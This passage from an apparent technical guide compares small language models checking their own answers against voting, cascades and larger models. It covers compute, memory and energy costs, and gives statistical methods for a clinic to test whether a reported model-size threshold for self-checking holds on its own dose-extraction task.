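The training signal is probably at least as important. Training a small model to copy a much larger model's traces rewards it for producing similar text, whether or not it can follow the reasoning. Rewarding it for correct verdicts on its own solutions trains it on mistakes it makes, and it can earn that reward only by distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model also began by copying examples, but then went through reinforcement learning on the same game, which strengthened the habits that led to correct answers.

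This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies varied breadth, amount of data and training signal separately. A direct test would train 1.5B, 7B and 32B models from one family on the same examples, with a reward for correct verdicts, and report both error rates for each model's verdicts on its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues come closest to this test, but they tested no model larger than 7B.

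The results suggest that a small model could be worth training for the clinic if it has one narrow job, such as extracting doses from a standard form, and staff have already marked thousands of answers right or wrong. There is much less reason to expect the same from a small general assistant trained on a few long reasoning traces.

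## Pricing a larger model against more checking

Computing time spent on a check could instead go towards a better first answer from a larger model. A common rule for roughly comparing the computation each option needs is that a model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it generates.

A 4B model that writes a 500-token answer performs about 4 trillion operations (2 × 4 billion × 500). A 500-token check brings the total to 8 trillion. A 14B model performs 14 trillion operations to write a 500-token answer without a check, which is as much computation as 3.5 passes of 500 tokens by the 4B model.

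The rule counts active parameters, which favours mixture-of-experts models. Google DeepMind's 26B A4B has 3.8B active parameters, so a 500-token answer takes 3.8 trillion operations. By this count, answering once with that model uses less compute than answering and checking with a dense 4B model, but all 25.2B parameters must fit in memory.

The example also assumes both models write equally long answers. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), which measured the energy Qwen models use to reply to a thank-you, found that larger models tend to write more. A check can also be much longer than 500 tokens if thinking is on.

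### What the rule leaves out

A model also has to read its input, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. For a 200-token question, the 4B model reads 200 tokens to answer and 700 to check the answer, which adds 7.2 trillion operations. The 14B model reads only the 200-token question, which adds 5.6 trillion. The totals are now 15.2 and 19.6 trillion, so the small model with a check uses 78% as many operations as the larger model, up from 57%. In practice, reading makes less difference than this, because hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt at once and software can often reuse its earlier work if the check continues the same conversation.

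Generating text is slower because the model produces one token at a time, using all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. It stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Qwen3 4B, whose weights take up 2.49 GB at 4 bits, while its cache for a 32,000-token response takes up 4.42 GB.

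The hardware also has to fetch the weights from memory for every token. For a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A busy server batches requests, handling many together and fetching the weights once for all of them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports the energy used per generated token on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. Qwen3 8B used 4.70 joules at the smallest batch size and 0.10 at the largest, and Qwen3 32B used 12.85 and 0.30. Batching reduced the energy per token more than 40-fold for both models, while the larger model, with four times as many parameters, used only about three times as much energy as the smaller one.

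Waiting time depends on whether the work can happen in parallel. Five independent attempts can run side by side, but a check can't start until the answer is finished. Adding hardware doesn't shorten that wait much. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, found that four processors made DeepSeek's distilled 14B model only 1.7 times as fast as one did, and made 1.5B models slower.

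### A 14B threshold for cost

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include the cache in their cost formula and arrive at a 14B threshold of their own. With *L* for the tokens generated per attempt and *S* for the length of the prompt, the formula is

cost = 2NPL + 2rNSDL + rNDL² + 2ISDL + INDL²

*N* is the number of attempts, *P* the number of active parameters and *D* the size of the cache per token. *r* reflects how many parts of the model share each cache entry. *I* is the number of operations the hardware can perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data.

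- 2NPL is the rule of two operations per parameter per token.
- 2rNSDL and rNDL² are the arithmetic of relating each new token to the prompt and to the tokens already generated.
- 2ISDL is the cost of fetching the prompt's part of the cache. It doesn't include *N*, because attempts at the same question can share this part.
- INDL² is the cost of fetching the rest of the cache, which each attempt has to itself.

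The formula doesn't count fetching the weights, because Sadhukhan and colleagues assume a server with large batches. It also omits the initial processing of the prompt.

The squared terms make long reasoning resource-intensive. Doubling the output quadruples them, since there are twice as many tokens and each attends to twice as many earlier tokens on average. For outputs over about 4,000 tokens, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that the cache-related terms are 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first term. They matter much less for a 500-token answer. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates a similar effect on energy use, with Qwen3 1.7B using 3.35 times as much energy to reason for 4,063 tokens as for 2,048.

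Small models lose most of their efficiency advantage when the cache is counted, because cache size grows much more slowly than parameter count. Qwen3 0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, although its weights take up only 1.2 GB. Qwen3 32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues equate 8,000 tokens from a 14B model with 24,000 from a 4B model when they count only operations, but with only about 9,000 when they include the cache.

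The study then tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on the 2024 AIME to find the most accurate way to use a given budget. Reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens was a good use of the budget only for the 14B and 32B models. Below 14B, moving to a larger model improved accuracy more than using the same budget for longer reasoning or more attempts. Results were similar on the 2025 AIME and a set of 50 programming problems.

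This result offers little support for the Oak Ridge team's 14B threshold, because no model in *Kinetics* judges its own answers. In the tests with repeated attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, as if an oracle had picked the best one. The *Kinetics* threshold describes when extra computing is worthwhile on hard mathematics and code, and a model well below it could still be good at spotting its own errors.

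The threshold also depends on factors other than reasoning ability. In DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models it is 7B, which Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute to an unusual design. The 7B model needs only 1.75 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while the 14B model needs 6 GB. They also found that small models become competitive again if the software fetches only the most relevant parts of the cache. Their results may not apply to the clinic's workstation, because they warn that in local use fetching the weights can take most of the time and smaller models may be the better choice.

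The threshold moves again when memory is the limiting resource. Kim and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 family on the 2025 AIME to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of memory between weights and cache. They put the boundary at about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of a 4B model stored at 8 bits. Below it, memory was better used for larger weights than for more cache. For example, the 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens of reasoning beat the 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000, though by their figures both need about 3.9 GB. Majority voting was a good use of memory only above the boundary.

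This study is slightly closer to self-validation because Kim and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped. Some of the extra tokens were therefore a forced second look, but the study doesn't measure its effect separately.

### Voting, rewriting or a larger model

Mirzaei compared checking with voting when both used the same number of tokens, testing Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, for example, the 3B model got 83.3% right with Self-Refine, using an average of 1,436 tokens per question, and 88.1% with voting using the same number of tokens.

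Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A version of Reflexion that always retries scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below voting. Neither improved with size, and the largest loss was at 7B. Ten of the study's 36 differences are statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons within each combination. Only two are significant after correcting across all 36, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single result.

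Selection improved with model size. In one test, the model wrote eight solutions and then picked one as the best. Mirzaei compared that choice with a majority vote over the same eight solutions, so the two methods differed only in how they chose the answer.

| Model | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model picks | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
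| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

At 7B, the remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but that doesn't make the 7B model a good judge. It disagreed with the vote on only 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions, compared with 30 for the 1.5B model, and when only the 7B model or only the vote was right, it was usually the vote. The 7B model mostly caught up by making the same choice as the vote, which is available without a separate judging step.

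The 7B result on MATH-500 is less certain than the others because Mirzaei limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. On the 109 questions that every method answered, letting the 7B model choose the answer scored 2.7 points higher than voting at equal cost. Those questions are probably easier than average, so neither result is clearly right.

Mirzaei didn't compare the compute needed for checking with that needed for a larger model, but the published token counts allow the comparison. The next table applies the two-operation rule to the GSM8K results. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by trillions of operations per question, counting only generated tokens.

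| Model | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote over 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.1% / 0.9 | 72.0% / 5.4 | 80.9% / 14.2 |
| 3B | 84.4% / 1.8 | 83.3% / 8.6 | 89.0% / 28.8 |
| 7B | 90.1% / 4.0 | 88.7% / 19.2 | 93.4% / 63.8 |

A single attempt by the 7B model was more accurate than 16 attempts by the 3B model and took about a seventh of the operations. The 3B model beat the 1.5B model in the same way. On MATH-500, one attempt by the larger model in each pair was about as accurate as 16 by the smaller one and took a seventh to an eighth of the operations.

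Within this family, using a larger model was a much more efficient way to gain accuracy than any kind of extra work by a smaller one. The advantage would be smaller on a workstation, where 16 parallel attempts can share each fetch of the weights. It also depends on how much accuracy the next size adds. According to *ThinkBit* (2026), moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 8B raises the AIME score from 41.4% to 71.2%, but moving from 8B to 14B raises it only to 73.6%, while the weights grow from 16.4 GB to 29.5 GB.

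### Fitting a larger model into the same memory

Storing a larger model's weights at lower precision may allow it to fit in a fixed amount of memory. The table shows the memory needs of Qwen3 models, in gigabytes, as reported by Kim and colleagues.

| Model | Weights, 4-bit | Weights, 8-bit | Weights, 16-bit | Cache for 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.40 | 3.20 |
| 1.7B | 1.26 | 1.93 | 3.78 | 3.20 |
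| 4B | 2.49 | 4.19 | 7.49 | 4.12 |
| 8B | 5.68 | 8.94 | 15.26 | 4.12 |
| 14B | 9.30 | 15.50 | 27.51 | 4.58 |
| 32B | 18.01 | 32.66 | 61.02 | 7.32 |

The 14B model at 4 bits needs hardly more memory than the 8B model at 8 bits, and much less than the 8B model at 16 bits.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy reasoning models lose at lower precision. The figures below are averages over five mathematics, science and programming benchmarks for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, using one common quantization method.

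| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −1.4 points | −16.6 points |
| 7B | 63.3% | −1.1 points | −6.8 points |
| 14B | 71.9% | −1.9 points | −5.3 points |
| 32B | 74.5% | −0.8 points | −3.2 points |

At 4 bits, the losses are small at every size, and the 14B model still scores well above the 7B model at full precision. At 3 bits, the smallest model loses a third of its accuracy. More extreme compression can cause much larger losses. *ThinkBit* lists a version of Qwen3 1.7B with about one bit per parameter that scores 28.7% on MATH-500, compared with 91.2% for the original.

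The best precision also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that 4-bit precision generally made the best use of memory on GPQA's science questions, but not on the AIME, where the 8B model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues likewise found larger losses from reduced precision on harder mathematics. A clinic that mostly needs medical knowledge might therefore prefer the larger model at 4 bits, while one that mostly needs calculations might not.

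These studies measure answers, not verdicts, so they don't show whether a model becomes more lenient towards its own errors at 4 bits.

### Energy on ordinary hardware

*Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (Harada, Alba and Luque, 2026) tested six models between 1.1B and 7B parameters on a desktop computer without a graphics card. Parameter count tracked resource use well but didn't predict accuracy. When the computer's resources were restricted further, accuracy stayed the same and the larger models slowed down the most.

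Output length can affect energy use as much as model size. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 98.6 joules per prompt for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3,590 for Qwen3.5 4B with thinking on, about 36 times as much. The 4B model has eight times as many parameters and wrote nearly four times as many tokens, so if energy scaled with parameters times tokens, it would use about 31 times as much. Turning on thinking for a check can therefore use more energy than switching to the next larger model.

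### Cost per correct answer for four options

The system that costs least to run can cost more overall because of its wrong answers. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) measure running costs and errors on the same scale by assigning a price to each error, each second of waiting and each question the system declines to answer. The same approach can compare a small model alone, a small model with a self-check, a small model that passes rejected answers to a larger one, and the larger model alone.

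The accuracies in this example are illustrative. The 4B model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. Its check accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which gives a verifier gain of 5.7 points. The 14B model gets 900 right, made up of 95% of the questions the 4B model got right and 70% of those it got wrong. Every answer and every check is 500 tokens long, so a 14B answer takes as much compute as 3.5 passes of the 4B model.

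| Option | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Rejected, no answer | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 800 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Small model with self-check | 720 | 120 | 160 | 2,000 |
| Small model, rejected answers to larger | 852 | 148 | 0 | 2,560 |
| Larger model alone | 900 | 100 | 0 | 3,500 |

With all prices expressed in passes, the cost per correct accepted answer is

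(passes + errors × price of an error + rejections × price of a rejection) / right answers given

A rejection should carry a penalty, since somebody still has to deal with the question, and here it is a tenth of the penalty for an error. The table shows the number of passes per correct accepted answer, counting penalties, as the penalty for an error rises.

| Price of an error | Small alone | Small with self-check | Small, then larger | Larger alone |
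|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 192 | 177 | 115 |

The small model alone has the lowest total in passes when an error counts as fewer than about 19 passes, and above that the larger model alone does. Neither option with a self-check ever has the lowest total. Even if rejections added nothing to the total, the self-check alone would be lowest only when an error counted as between about 18 and 20 passes.

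At Verma's smallest batch size, generating 500 tokens with Qwen3 8B uses 2,350 joules, or about a hundredth of a cent of electricity at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nineteen passes therefore cost around a fifth of a cent, excluding hardware, and the choice changes when an error costs about that much. Zellinger and Thomson work out a price of $333 for an error in medical diagnosis, based on malpractice payouts. That is probably too low, because it leaves out harm to patients that doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

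At such prices, the choice depends almost entirely on the number of errors, and a better check would change the result. If the small model's check accepted only 20% of wrong answers, passing the rejected ones to the larger model would give 908 right answers and 92 wrong ones for 2,840 passes. This would be more accurate and cost less than using the larger model alone, because the system keeps some right answers that the larger model would have missed. The two options break even when the check accepts about 26% of wrong answers. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested on GSM8K accepted more than a third of their wrong answers.

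The example probably also overstates the benefit of passing rejected questions to the larger model. It assumes that the larger model does as well on these questions as on others of the same kind, but they are probably harder for both models.

Zellinger and Thomson found the same pattern in real systems on difficult MATH problems, though with much larger models. A first model answered each question, estimated the probability that its answer was right, and passed doubtful questions to Qwen3's 235B model. If waiting was free, using the 235B model for everything was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was the system that started with Llama 3.1 405B. It remained the better choice in most scenarios, even when errors cost up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the 70B Llama 3.3 but better at judging its own answers. It also graded the answers against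 the key, which may have biased the results slightly in its favor.

Waiting time can favour the smaller model, because the 235B model reasons at length. When Zellinger and Thomson priced waiting at $30 an hour, the 235B model alone became the better choice once an error cost $10, rather than $0.10.

Systems that combine two models can also save money by declining some questions before they reach the larger model. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let the small model decline a question instead of always passing it on. On average, the systems declined 4.1% more often, while costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. This works because the larger model often fails on the questions the small model gets wrong.

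In another variant of the combined option, the small model is trained to query a stronger one for missing facts, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. Running both models locally keeps the clinic's questions private but takes more memory than running the larger one alone. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen3 4B and 14B together need 11.8 GB, compared with 9.3 GB for the 14B model.

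## Testing for a threshold on your own task

Reported minimum sizes for self-checking vary with the model family, the task and the kind of check, so anyone relying on it has to test it on their own material. Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples uses a local model to read drug doses from referral letters. Its workstation can run models of up to 14B parameters, and the clinic wants to find the smallest model worth asking to review its own answers.

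### Deciding what would count as success

The clinic should first write down the exact check: the review prompt, the number of rounds, the token limit, the precision of the weights, and whether thinking is on. If it changes any of these later, it is testing a different check.

Next, the clinic has to choose the smallest accuracy gain that would make the review worth the extra waiting time, which might be 3 points. It has to choose before it sees any results, because with enough letters even a half-point gain can be statistically distinguishable from zero. It should also name a baseline besides the unreviewed answers, preferably a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens.

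### Choosing the models

The test needs at least four closely spaced sizes from one family, with at least one on each side of the suspected threshold. Qwen3 is no longer new, but its dense models come in 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B, which are more closely spaced than the sizes in current families. To test a claimed 14B threshold, the natural choice is 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B. The clinic can't run the 32B model, so it uses the four sizes from 1.7B to 14B.

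The clinic then repeats the test in a second model family, such as Gemma 4. It should use the same software and precision for both families. Chen and colleagues ran their Qwen models and their Gemma model with different software, so they treat the comparison between the two families as only a rough guide.

### Saving, scoring and splitting the answers

Each model answers every question once, and the clinic saves those first answers and applies every check to them. If each check started from new answers, some of the difference between checks would come from luck in the first attempt. Saving the answers also means that studying selective revision takes little compute. Chen and colleagues had each model revise every answer once. They could then calculate, without generating more text, what any rule for choosing between the first and revised answers would have scored.

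Having two results for each question also makes the test more sensitive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates, for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, that a paired test typically needs less than half the number of questions given by the formula for separate samples.

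Labels should come from people or an exact rule, not from another language model. Even exact rules can be too strict. When Chen and colleagues regraded mathematics answers with algebra software, 92 of the 4B model's 326 readable answers changed from wrong to right, because the original grader had compared text and missed equivalent expressions. The measured effect of revision stayed the same, since the original grader had been equally strict before and after revision. Its errors would have distorted the results of an accept-or-reject check, because every right answer that the grader marked wrong and the model approved would have counted as a false acceptance.

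Finally, the clinic splits its letters in half at random. It uses one half to choose prompts and cutoffs and the other half only for the final result. Without the split, choosing the best performer can make a useless prompt look helpful. If 10% of answers change and the clinic tries five useless review prompts on 870 letters, the best of them will appear to raise accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues kept the labels of the second half encrypted until they had fixed their cutoffs.

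### How many questions the test needs

A revision can change an answer without changing whether it is right. Only the questions where correctness changes show whether revision helps, and McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses nothing else:

z = (repaired − spoiled) / √(repaired + spoiled)

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The number of questions needed depends on *p*, the share of all answers whose correctness changes, and *g*, the gain to be detected. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula that it attributes to Connor (1987):

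n = (1.960·√p + 0.842·√(p − g²))² / g²

The 1.960 sets the 5% significance level. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real gain of this size four times in five. If revision changes the correctness of 10% of answers and the gain is 3 points,

n = (1.960 × 0.3162 + 0.842 × 0.3148)² / 0.0009 ≈ 870

Among 870 answers, we expect revision to repair about 57 and spoil about 30. The clinic needs 870 letters in the reporting half alone, so it has to label about 1,740. It can use the same letters and labels for every model.

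The next table gives the number for other cases.

| Answers whose correctness changes | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 979 | 434 | 155 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 312 |
| 20% | 3,923 | 1,742 | 626 |

The clinic won't know the share of changed answers in advance, but it can estimate it from the tuning half. If it has only a fixed number of letters, it can turn the calculation round and ask what the test could detect:

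smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.80 × √(p/n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) estimates the smallest gain that a comparison of two methods on 200 questions could reliably have detected. Only the first method was right on 18 questions and only the second on 17, which put that gain at 8.3 points. Many self-correction studies are not much larger. If 10% of answers changed, a test with 400 questions could reliably detect a gain of 4.4 points, and one with 150 questions a gain of 7.2 points. A result of "no significant gain" from a test that small is weak evidence against a gain of 3 points.

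Detecting a 3-point gain here means distinguishing it from zero, which is easier than showing that the gain is at least 3 points. If the true gain were 5 points and 10% of answers changed, the clinic would need about 1,900 letters to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain below 3 points.

The version of McNemar's test also matters when few answers change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which 16 of 161 patients changed for the better and 6 for the worse. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, the mid-p variant gives 0.035, and the exact version gives 0.053. They advise against the exact version because it is too cautious, and recommend either of the other two. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

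Accept-or-reject checks need a different calculation because they leave answers unchanged. The false acceptance rate is hard to measure because it depends only on wrong answers. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time has to answer about 960 questions to produce that many, and one that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 1,920. On a fixed set of questions, the largest models usually make the fewest errors, so their false acceptance rates are the least certain.

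All these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. If one letter contains five doses, the model's five answers may share a mistake, so the clinic should calculate its intervals by resampling whole letters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples all paraphrases of a question together. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. As another precaution, it includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them must be noise, so a clinic that sees a 3-point "gain" needs to look for a fault.

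### Gaps between sizes and all-or-nothing scores

A test can only show that a threshold lies between the largest size that failed and the smallest that passed. If a paper gives a single number instead, it is usually the size of a model that happened to be available. A false threshold is easiest to spot when it is the first size tested after a wide gap, such as the one in the Oak Ridge study, which tested no models between 3B and 14B.

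A score that gives no credit for partly right answers can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a form has 20 fields and counts as right only if every field is right. Across four models of increasing size from the same family, accuracy per field rises from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%. If errors in different fields are independent, the share of perfect forms rises from 1% to 4%, 12% and 36%. Someone who saw only the share of perfect forms might conclude that the ability appears at the largest size.

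Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains most reports of abilities that appear suddenly in large models. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, accuracy on arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. They also examined a list of sudden abilities that other researchers had compiled from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives partial credit.

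Small test sets add to the effect. A model that gets one question in 500 right will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, all the GPT-3 models did better than chance.

Other researchers accept part of this argument. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps when scored with other metrics. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cutoff for a jump, although most people would call the last step sudden.

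Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, from 0.3B to 32B parameters, on the same mixture of text. On MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, fell below about 2.2. The same turning point appeared when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. A second continuous score, the Brier score, improved before that point, but they argue that this need not mean better answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

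Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally once they had reached the same loss. A developer can lower a small model's loss by training it on more text, so even if the jumps are real, the parameter count at which they occur would shift with the amount of training. This is one more reason to record the exact model version.

A self-check can produce the same illusion, because a verdict is also all or nothing. Suppose a 4B model typically gives its own wrong answers a 55% probability of being correct, and an 8B model gives its own 45%. If each model approves answers it rates above 50%, the 4B model approves most of its errors and the 8B model rejects most of them, although their estimates differ only slightly. The clinic can check for this by recording the probabilities and plotting them against model size. If the probabilities change gradually while the verdicts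 jump, the jump comes from the cutoff, and a different cutoff may make the smaller model usable.

The all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters to the user. If a single wrong field makes a form useless, the clinic needs the model that fills in 36% of forms perfectly over the one that manages 12%. But it shouldn't expect the same jump from the next larger model or on another task.

### Luck in training

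Developers usually release one model of each size, but training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the training text are random, and a number called a seed determines both.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned a general method and one of networks that had not. Larger networks learned the method more often. The average score rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common score jumped. A graph with one network per size could show either a steady rise or a sudden threshold, depending on the seeds.

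They found something similar in a real language model. They reset the top layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B in 80 different random ways and trained each copy on the same mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others did at least as well as guessing. All the 1.5B copies reached about that level. The 0.5B copies still split into two groups when the researchers measured loss on the right answers instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the split.

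*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten published training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten models at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but some of the smaller models never did.

Testing only one model per size can suggest a threshold where none exists. Suppose the chance that training produces a reliable self-checker rises steadily across four sizes, from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%. With one model per size, the results would still show a clean switch from failure to success 54% of the time, and the switch could fall in any of the three gaps between sizes.

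These experiments used very small or partly retrained models, so they don't show how much chance in training matters at 8B or 14B. The clinic can't retrain Qwen3 to find out, but it can test a second model family and, where one exists, another version of the same size. If it fine-tunes its own checker, it should train each size with several seeds.

### Unreadable answers, prompts and families

Unreadable answers can create a threshold if small models produce more of them, so the clinic should report the share of unreadable answers at every model size, before and after the check. Chen and colleagues excluded any pairing of model and task with a quarter or more of its answers unreadable. Even below that limit, the clinic should separate gains due to changed answers from gains due to newly readable ones.

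The wording of the review prompt can affect the measured result more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the prompt with Qwen3.5 4B on MMLU. Accuracy appeared to rise by 10.5 points with the original wording and by 11.0 points when the prompt requested a very short justification. It fell by 1.0 point when the prompt invited the model to work through every option again, mostly because the longer responses ran out of tokens. The real effect of changed answers was at most half a point in each case.

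A prompt can also affect large and small models differently. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, picked out 115 benchmark problems on which models of up to 10B parameters had beaten much larger ones. On the GSM8K problems among them, small models led by 13.1 points with no length limit, but large models led by 7.7 when all the models had to answer in under 50 words. There were only 13 such problems, and Hakim had selected them because the large models did badly with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt would probably have narrowed the gap. The result is still a good reason to test every model size with at least two prompts, because a threshold that moves when the wording changes reflects the prompt rather than the parameter count.

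You can check whether a published threshold confounds model size with model family, as the Oak Ridge one does, by keeping only the models in the largest family and seeing whether the threshold remains.

### Why four models can't prove a threshold

Chen and colleagues compared revision in small and larger Qwen3.5 models, but they used only four models, so an exact test that shuffles the models between the two groups can't give a p-value below one third. An analysis that treated the models' thousands of answers as the sample gave a p-value below one in ten million, but answers are the wrong sample for a claim about model size.

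The lowest possible p-value depends on how many models you test, not on how many questions you ask them. It is 0.1 with six models in two groups of three, and about 0.03 with eight models in two groups of four.

It is easier to support a claim that gains rise with size than a claim that there is a threshold. Four models can be ranked by gain in 24 orders, so if size made no difference, gains would rise at every step from the smallest model to the largest 1 time in 24. With two families of four, this would happen in both 1 time in 576. That result would be good evidence of a trend, but it wouldn't establish a threshold.

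### Reading a series of four models

Suppose the clinic runs its test on 870 letters and gets these made-up results.

| Model | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 44 | 61 | −2.0 points | −4.3 to +0.4 |
| 4B | 50 | 41 | +1.0 points | −1.1 to +3.2 |
| 8B | 55 | 32 | +2.6 points | +0.5 to +4.7 |
| 14B | 52 | 22 | +3.4 points | +1.5 to +5.4 |

The intervals come from

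gain ± 1.96 × √((p − g²)/n)

The clinic has no good evidence that the 8B model gains more than the 4B model, so it can't conclude that the threshold lies between them, even though the interval for the gain includes zero at 4B and excludes it at 8B. The two gains differ by only 1.6 points, and if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +4.6. Because both models read the same letters, the clinic could get a more accurate interval by comparing the two gains letter by letter.

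The results fit a gradual rise at least as well as a threshold. A straight line that rises 1.8 points with each doubling of size passes within half a point of all four gains.

The clinic also ran four tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to multiply each p-value by four. The 14B result stays significant at 0.002, but the 8B result rises from 0.014 to 0.055 and is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

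The 1.7B model fails the clinic's standard of 3 points, since the top of its interval is only 0.4. None of the others clearly passes or fails. The clinic can conclude that reviewing helps the 14B model on these letters, and that it helps the 14B model more than the 1.7B one, by 5.4 points (interval 2.4 to 8.4). It can't conclude that the 14B model gains at least 3 points, that a 32B model would gain more, or that a 14B model from another family would gain anything. If the clinic needs to decide now, the 14B model is the only reasonable candidate for a review step, and labelling more letters would be the best way to find out whether the step is worth adding.

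### A short form for reporting a threshold

The form below has room for what a reader needs to judge or repeat the test. The entries continue the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family and version | Qwen3, post-trained, 4-bit weights, thinking off |
| Sizes, total and active | 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B; all dense, so the two counts are equal |
| Task and labels | Doses from referral letters; two nurses labelled 870 letters for the result and 870 for tuning |
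| Check | One review of every answer; full prompt and token limit attached |
| Baseline | First answer, and a majority vote with the same number of tokens |
| Gain required | 3 points, fixed in advance |
| Unreadable answers | Share at each size, before and after the review |
| Result | Repaired, spoiled, gain and 95% interval at each size |
| Threshold | None established; 1.7B ruled out, 4B to 14B undecided |
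| Second family | Gemma 4, not yet tested |

For an accept-or-reject check, the result line should list the false acceptance rate, false rejection rate and coverage instead of the repaired and spoiled answers.

The clinic should repeat the test if it changes the model version, the precision of the weights, the thinking setting, the prompt or the software that runs the model. A new letter template or a new group of patients is also a reason to retest.

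You can spot some warning signs without labels. The share of answers the model changes or rejects may drift from its level in the test, or more answers may be unreadable. A small labelled sample each month would also show whether the accuracy of the first answers has changed. If it has risen, the break-even point has risen too, and a check that used to help may now do harm.
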